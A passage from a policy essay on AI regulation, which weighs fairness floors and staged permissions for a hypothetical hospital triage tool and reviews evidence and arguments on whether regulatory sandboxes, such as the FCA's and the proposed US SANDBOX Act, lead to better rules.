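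The floor also has a drawback, because moving from A to B prevents 75 missed cases among women but adds 175 among men. The adjustment narrows the gap mostly by making the tool worse for men. The regulator could instead require at least 90% sensitivity for each sex. That would rule out both A and B and raise the total cost of booking by £39,000, but the tool would miss fewer men and women than under B. A floor for each group is often safer than a limit on the gap alone, since nobody can meet it by making the tool worse for the better-served group.

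### When 400 cases are too few

Suppose the percentages come from a test on 400 urgent patients, 200 of each sex. A found four more of these patients than B, a difference of one percentage point. If each configuration had been tested on a different set of 400 patients, that difference would have a margin of error of about four points either way, too wide to tell which was more sensitive.

The four-point difference between B and C is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points, but the decision is clear across that range. Even at 0.5 points, C would prevent £250,000 of harm a year in emergency care, far more than the cost of its extra computing. Even at 7.5 points, it would prevent only £15,000 of harm a year in booking, far less than that cost.

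The test is too small to apply the floor reliably. The margin of error is between five and six points for both A's eight-point gap and B's three-point gap, so both ranges include the five-point limit. Even C's true gap could be as high as six points, although its measured gap is two. Testing all the configurations on the same patients would not narrow these ranges, because each gap would still compare two different groups of people, men and women. To show that B meets the limit, the company would need about 1,600 urgent patients of each sex, assuming the measured gap stayed at three points.

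The rule therefore needs to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, and it can require stronger proof, as well as better performance, for riskier uses. For emergency care, the regulator might require the whole range to fall within the limit, which would keep even C out of full use until the company had tested it further. For booking, the regulator might accept a measured gap below five points and ask for another check after six months.

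### Thresholds, processes and staged permissions

A fixed threshold, such as 90% sensitivity for each sex, is easy to understand and treats competitors alike. It works best where people understand the harm well and have a reliable test for it. But a threshold that suits emergency care may be wasteful for booking. Buscemi and colleagues likewise argue that assessments in different fields need different metrics and thresholds. A fixed threshold also gives a company little reason to improve once it has passed.

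A required process, such as EN 18286, tells a company how to manage risk without specifying the result. Such a rule can cover many kinds of system and takes longer to become outdated, but a company could follow every step and still sell a poor product. The amended Act lets companies scale their quality management to their size, provided they keep the rigour needed to comply. However, size is a poor guide to risk, because a company with 20 employees could sell a triage tool to every hospital in a country.

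The Omnibus also contains a rule that combines the two approaches. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if a system is intended to generate such material, or if this is a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law's explanatory text mentions refusal training and filters but lets developers choose. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Developers can adopt more efficient methods as these appear, but they have to predict what a regulator will consider sufficient.

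Under staged permissions, a company may use its system more widely as evidence accumulates. The triage tool could begin by running alongside nurses without influencing them. It could then reorder the queue while nurses still checked every patient, and later handle some patients alone. At 10,000 urgent cases a year, the service would take about four months to see the 3,200 it needs to check B's gap.

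Permissions should also tighten when results worsen. For instance, if sensitivity for women fell below 90%, nurses would go back to checking everyone. The regulator should set these conditions and the review dates before the trial starts, because a company that has already sold the tool will have strong reasons to oppose new restrictions.

This approach requires more work from the regulator and depends on finding out what happened to each patient. If the tool misses a patient who then goes to another hospital, the service may never learn of the mistake. Staged permissions are therefore most useful where a system could do serious harm, the early evidence is thin, and people can trace the outcomes. For a booking tool, a threshold and an annual check would probably be enough.

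### Should anyone put a price on rights?

The most basic objection to the formula is that it puts equal treatment, privacy and lives on the same scale as computing bills. A large enough saving could then justify almost any harm, especially if the people who suffer it are few or poor. The company also keeps the saving while the patients bear the harm.

Floors address much of this objection because the regulator applies them before anyone compares costs. They can prohibit unlawful discrimination, set a minimum standard of care for each group, and protect the privacy of people who never agreed to take part. Similarly, under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must respect the essence of that right and be necessary and proportionate. This allows balancing, but it doesn't allow a right to be removed in exchange for money.

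Setting floors still requires judgement. No test could prove a gap of zero, however many patients it included, and the five-point limit could increase the total number of missed cases. The draft risk management standard has an annex on fundamental rights, which includes a part on setting criteria for acceptable interference with them. Someone has to set those criteria with or without a formula, but using the formula makes them state how many men and women their choice is likely to affect.

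The regulator can often use a break-even value, as with the £118, instead of putting an exact price on a harm. Where reasonable people would disagree about whether the harm is above or below that value, the regulator should not decide by calculation alone, but should give patients and the public a say.

### Falling costs and unusual companies

A requirement can become too lenient as safeguards improve. For example, Anthropic's classifiers used far less computing after around a year of development. A rule that excused developers from using such classifiers because of the computing they used would soon have been out of date, and so would a rule that required the 2025 design.

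Setting a date to review a requirement helps, but setting a price that triggers a review can help more. In the booking example, C becomes the better choice once its computing cost falls below £0.11 per patient. If the price halved every year, it would reach that level in a little over two years. The regulator could publish the £0.11 figure and reconsider the rule when any supplier reaches it. Lessons from sandboxes can also prompt changes. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 57 requires reports to recommend revisions to the Act where relevant.

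A rule tied to the state of the art would update automatically, but perhaps slowly. The draft standard defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research. A company could keep using an inefficient safeguard, or claim that a better one was too new, until the rest of the industry had adopted the better one.

One company's result may also be a poor basis for a rule that covers everyone. The same fairness method barely affected the accuracy of one model of law students' exam results but made another much less accurate. A regulator that set a threshold from the first result could shut out companies whose data are harder to work with, while one that used the second would excuse poor engineering.

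Pooling evidence would help to distinguish these cases. Suppose five companies follow the same test plan and find that meeting the gap limit lowers sensitivity by 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 6 points. The average loss is 2.1 points, but four of the five lost less. The regulator should find out why the fifth company's sensitivity fell so much before setting the rule. If its patients are unusually hard to assess, it may need a different threshold. If it used a poor method, it can adopt one that worked for the others.

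Companies can pool such results without sharing patient records, which also fits the limits in Article 4a. But they may not want competitors to see their figures, and they can keep a sandbox exit report private. A regulator could require the measurements as a condition of joining a trial and publish them without the companies' names. If a field has only a few companies, competitors might still guess which results belong to whom, so the regulator would need to settle the terms of publication before testing began.

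## Do regulatory sandboxes lead to better rules?

Supporters claim that sandboxes help participating companies, teach regulators how to write better rules, and benefit the public. The evidence that they help companies is decent but disputed. A few rules trace back to supervised trials, but nobody has shown that the public is better off.

Nearly all the evidence comes from finance, because AI sandboxes are too new to have a track record. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 90 of them in 39 countries. In the EU, however, only one of the 27 member states had a working AI sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

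### Do sandboxes help the companies in them?

The best-known study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), covers the first five groups of companies to enter the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology, between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants. The main analysis covers 56 companies and compares those that had already entered with those that would enter later. Entry raised a company's chance of getting new funding in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average rate of 6.1%. The amount raised grew by about 15%, or $700,000, over the next two years.

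The researchers also matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never took part, and found almost the same increase in funding. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating, compared with 60% of the others. With so few companies, that 15-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

Selection could explain some of these gains. The FCA chose companies with a new product and a well-developed plan for testing it, and such companies might have done better anyway. Suppose strong applicants have an 80% chance of surviving and the others have a 50% chance. A regulator that admitted only the strong ones could report a survival rate 30 percentage points above that of the rejected applicants, even if its sandbox had no effect.

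Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this problem, because the FCA chose both. But a company may apply just as investors become interested, or put off fundraising until it has a place. Funding would then rise at entry even if the sandbox made no difference. Matching accounts only for recorded characteristics, such as age, industry and location. Researchers would learn more by comparing accepted and rejected applicants, but the FCA does not publish the names of those it rejects.

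Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan studied the same five groups in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022) and reached a less favourable conclusion. They paired 38 sandbox companies with 38 others from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox companies raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the others. But the sandbox companies' rate fell from 19.6% before entry to 16.2% afterwards, and the researchers found no significant improvement when they adjusted for age, location, industry and date.

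This suggests that the FCA picked promising companies but did not make them more successful. But a study of 38 pairs could easily miss a gain of three percentage points. The two studies also adjusted for company characteristics in different ways, so their disagreement is unresolved.

If sandboxes do attract money, this may be partly because investors treat admission as official approval. Cornelli and colleagues do not rule this out. They found larger effects for small, young companies and for foreign and first-time investors, and concluded that supervision gives investors better information. But investors who know little about a company would also rely most on official approval, so the pattern fits both explanations. Companies gained less if their chief executive already had a background in financial law, which points more clearly to the value of guidance.

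The appearance of regulatory approval matters more when a product can injure someone. A hospital might buy a triage tool because a regulator once supervised a trial of it, even if the company has since changed the model. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies that advertise their participation in a sandbox to state which version they tested and what the tests did not cover.

### Do regulators learn, and do rules change?

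Supervised trials have sometimes led to general rules. In 2004, long before the FCA's sandbox, the central bank of the Philippines let two telecoms companies offer mobile money under relaxed rules, and five years later it issued guidelines on electronic money. The nearest equivalents for AI are the guidance the MHRA recommended after its Airlock trials and South Korea's plan to change two laws on the use of unblurred video.

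Sandboxes do not necessarily lead to better rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (Allen, 2025) describes Douglas Sarro's research on Canadian regulators that admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to sandboxes. When the trials ended, the platforms still could not comply with the law. Instead of enforcing it, which would in effect have closed the businesses, the regulators made the exemptions permanent. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused serious harm.

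Some programmes have no good way to turn results into rules. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes but criticises earlier programmes at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for mostly giving individual companies approvals and legal assurances. He also thinks the annual reports to Congress under the SANDBOX Act, the US waiver bill, would be too infrequent and politically cumbersome to improve rules quickly.

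Under the bill, Congress could make the recommended changes by simple majority, without the usual delays in committee or the Senate (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). Even so, an agency could often update its own guidance sooner than Congress could vote.

Regulators' findings also depend on which companies volunteer. Allen points out that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about companies that already comply, or about those that claim the law does not apply to them. Estimates of how much a safeguard reduces accuracy or adds computing could therefore leave out both the most careless and the most efficient developers.

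### Does the public benefit?

Allen reviewed ten years of financial sandboxes and found benefits for participating companies but "scant—if any—hard evidence" of better public welfare. The studies she discusses mostly measure funding, survival and patents, which are gains to the companies. The FCA's own 2017 assessment listed four successes. Three (faster launches, easier access to finance and more products tested) mainly help companies. The fourth was that the FCA had worked with companies to build in consumer protections, which does not show how well those protections worked.

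Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or competition. Ahern cites a World Bank report in which policymakers gave mixed accounts of whether sandboxes had increased competition.

The best hint of a wider benefit comes from Hellmann and colleagues, who found that more start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after a company from it entered the sandbox, and more of the company's competitors raised money a year after it entered. The researchers suggest that competitors can copy arrangements the regulator has already accepted. But the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow anyway, and new start-ups help the public only if their products are good.

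Allen is a long-standing critic of sandboxes, and a lack of evidence that they benefit the public does not prove that they don't. She doubts the usefulness of generative AI partly because of errors that models made in 2024, which are a poor guide to current systems. Her main point still holds, because a company can raise £5 million for a triage tool without the tool getting any better at detecting heart attacks.

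### The main criticisms and the replies

Allen also warns that a regulator can become a "cheerleader" for the companies it has chosen. It may depend on them to explain complex technology, come to see risks as they do, and hesitate to share bad news with other regulators. Any close supervision carries some of this risk. A regulator can reduce it by assigning the sandbox and enforcement to different staff, and by consulting independent experts and the people the system affects. The risk is greatest where companies cannot survive without an exemption, as in Canada. The AI Act's sandboxes do not suspend legal requirements, so there are no exemptions to extend, although a friendly regulator could still interpret the law too leniently.

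The most heated dispute is over waivers. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) argues that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that companies would get a waiver automatically if an agency did not act within 90 days, and that the White House science office could overrule an agency's refusal. A coalition letter published by the WGA, the Hollywood writers' union, adds that the waivers could last a decade, far longer than any pilot needs.

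The bill's supporters reply that old rules can needlessly block useful products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* (2025) emphasises the bill's safeguards against health, safety and fraud risks and its regular reports to Congress. The chip designer Arm, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, says a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty. Kraus notes that the programme could not waive federal statutes, cancel state laws or remove consumers' existing rights to sue. His examples of rules that fit AI badly include transport regulations that assume a human driver.

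These replies show that some waivers could be useful, but they don't justify such long ones. Nabil would limit tests to one or two years, with short extensions, and would waive a rule only if it materially impeded testing or deployment. Any resulting reform would apply to all similar companies. He would leave the decisions to specialist regulators because the White House office lacks their expertise and enforcement powers.

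The argument has since spread to another bill, the CLARITY Act. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* announced a joint letter against the bill's "AI Innovation Labs".

Critics also say that sandboxes help only a few companies and use too many scarce experts. Allen cites a 2019 report from a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The AI Act requires authorities to keep up with demand for places, but the Datasphere Initiative warns that public bodies need more knowledge and capacity to work with companies effectively.

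Some sandboxes have the opposite problem and attract too few companies. Several US states' financial sandboxes had admitted nobody by late 2021, according to Nabil, while Hong Kong's had taken over 200 companies. He attributes the success of Utah's legal services sandbox, which accepted 31 companies in its first year, to clear eligibility rules, broad access and sustained contact with the regulator. Adding places will therefore not help if companies see little reason to apply.

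Secrecy is harder to resolve because disclosure that would help the public could expose companies' trade secrets. Allen notes that people affected by a trial may be unable to find out its terms, let alone object to them. The Datasphere Initiative, however, lists confidentiality among the concerns that keep companies out of sandboxes. It recommends publishing test methods and policy lessons while protecting confidential details, but that would still leave out the error rates that others need.

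Ahern warns that companies could seek out the most lenient sandbox, but so few EU sandboxes are open that this is still a prediction. Joint trials would make this harder for companies to do, but they are difficult to run. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first cross-border trial, which involved 23 regulators. Nine companies passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Allen found no second round. Common rules on evidence and admission would be easier to achieve than joint supervision, and would reduce the incentive to look for a lenient country.

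### How to evaluate a sandbox

In a fairer test, the regulator would reject unsafe or unready projects, then choose among the remaining applicants by lottery. Because chance decided who got in, later differences between the lottery's winners and losers would be much easier to attribute to the sandbox.

The test would need many companies. By the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two versions of a model, detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 75% would take

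16 × 0.675 × 0.325 / 0.15² ≈ 156 companies in each group.

That is more than the FCA admitted in its first five cohorts. But if each of the 27 EU countries admitted six companies by lottery and also followed six that missed out, each group would have 162 companies. The countries would need to offer similar support, or the average would not show large differences between them.

If a regulator did not want to turn away suitable companies, it could use the lottery to decide who entered in spring and who waited until autumn. This would be fairer but would measure only the effects of the first six months. A regulator that wanted to choose the companies itself could score every applicant and compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, since they should be similar. All three designs require applicants to agree to follow-up even if they don't get in.

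Nabil wants regulators to favour the projects that would teach them most, but a lottery could miss these. Reserving a few places outside the lottery would solve that problem. If rejected companies also benefit from what the regulator learns, comparing them with admitted companies would understate the sandbox's total effect. Comparing countries that open sandboxes at different times could help detect such benefits, although countries that open early may differ in other ways.

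The evaluators should publish the outcomes they will measure before the trial starts. For the triage tool, these could include urgent cases missed among men and among women, false alarms, waiting times and computing costs. To show whether they learned anything, regulators could record the rule they would have set before the trial, the rule they preferred afterwards, and which result, if any, changed their minds.

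Sandbox reports should also include failures and withdrawals. Suppose 20 companies test the same safeguard, and it works well for five. If only those five publish, the safeguard will appear to succeed every time, when the true rate is 25%. Follow-up also needs to continue after the trial. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* notes that public reports on sandboxes rarely examine the long-term success of products or companies.

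### Would something cheaper work as well?

A sandbox needs to achieve more than a regulator could by using the same staff in other ways. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 staff days a year. If a sandbox project with one company takes 100 days and an ordinary enquiry takes two, the regulator can supervise ten companies or answer 500 enquiries. The 2019 report that Allen cites concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. It also suggested risk-based licensing, which can make compliance cheaper for every company in a class.

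| Option | Companies it can reach | Evidence it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance office | Many | Where companies find the law unclear | Few measurements |
| Audit | Any that the regulator can inspect | How products perform in use | May find harm only after release |
| Open testbed | Any that submit a system | Accuracy, delay and energy use under equal conditions | Misses the behaviour of real users |
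| Sandbox without waivers | A few volunteers | Results in real conditions, with legal advice | Cannot test what the law forbids |
| Sandbox with waivers | A few volunteers | What happens under a different rule | The public may bear extra risk |

A regulator can combine these options. PYMNTS's *The ‘Sandbox’ Bill Bets on Faster AI Innovation* notes that the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox waives no consumer protection rules, so in practice it resembles a testbed with a regulator available.

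A testbed is usually the better place to start when measuring how much a safeguard reduces accuracy or adds computing, because it can compare many designs quickly and needs no legal exemption. A supervised trial becomes worthwhile when the result depends on how people behave, such as how carefully doctors check a draft note.

Waivers should be even rarer. US lenders must explain why they reject an applicant, and Kraus reports that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax this rule because some AI models are difficult to understand fully. Running such a model alongside the usual one would not show whether applicants the lender now rejects would repay, because they would receive no loans. A short waiver, with a cap on the number of loans and human review of every refusal, could let the lender find out.
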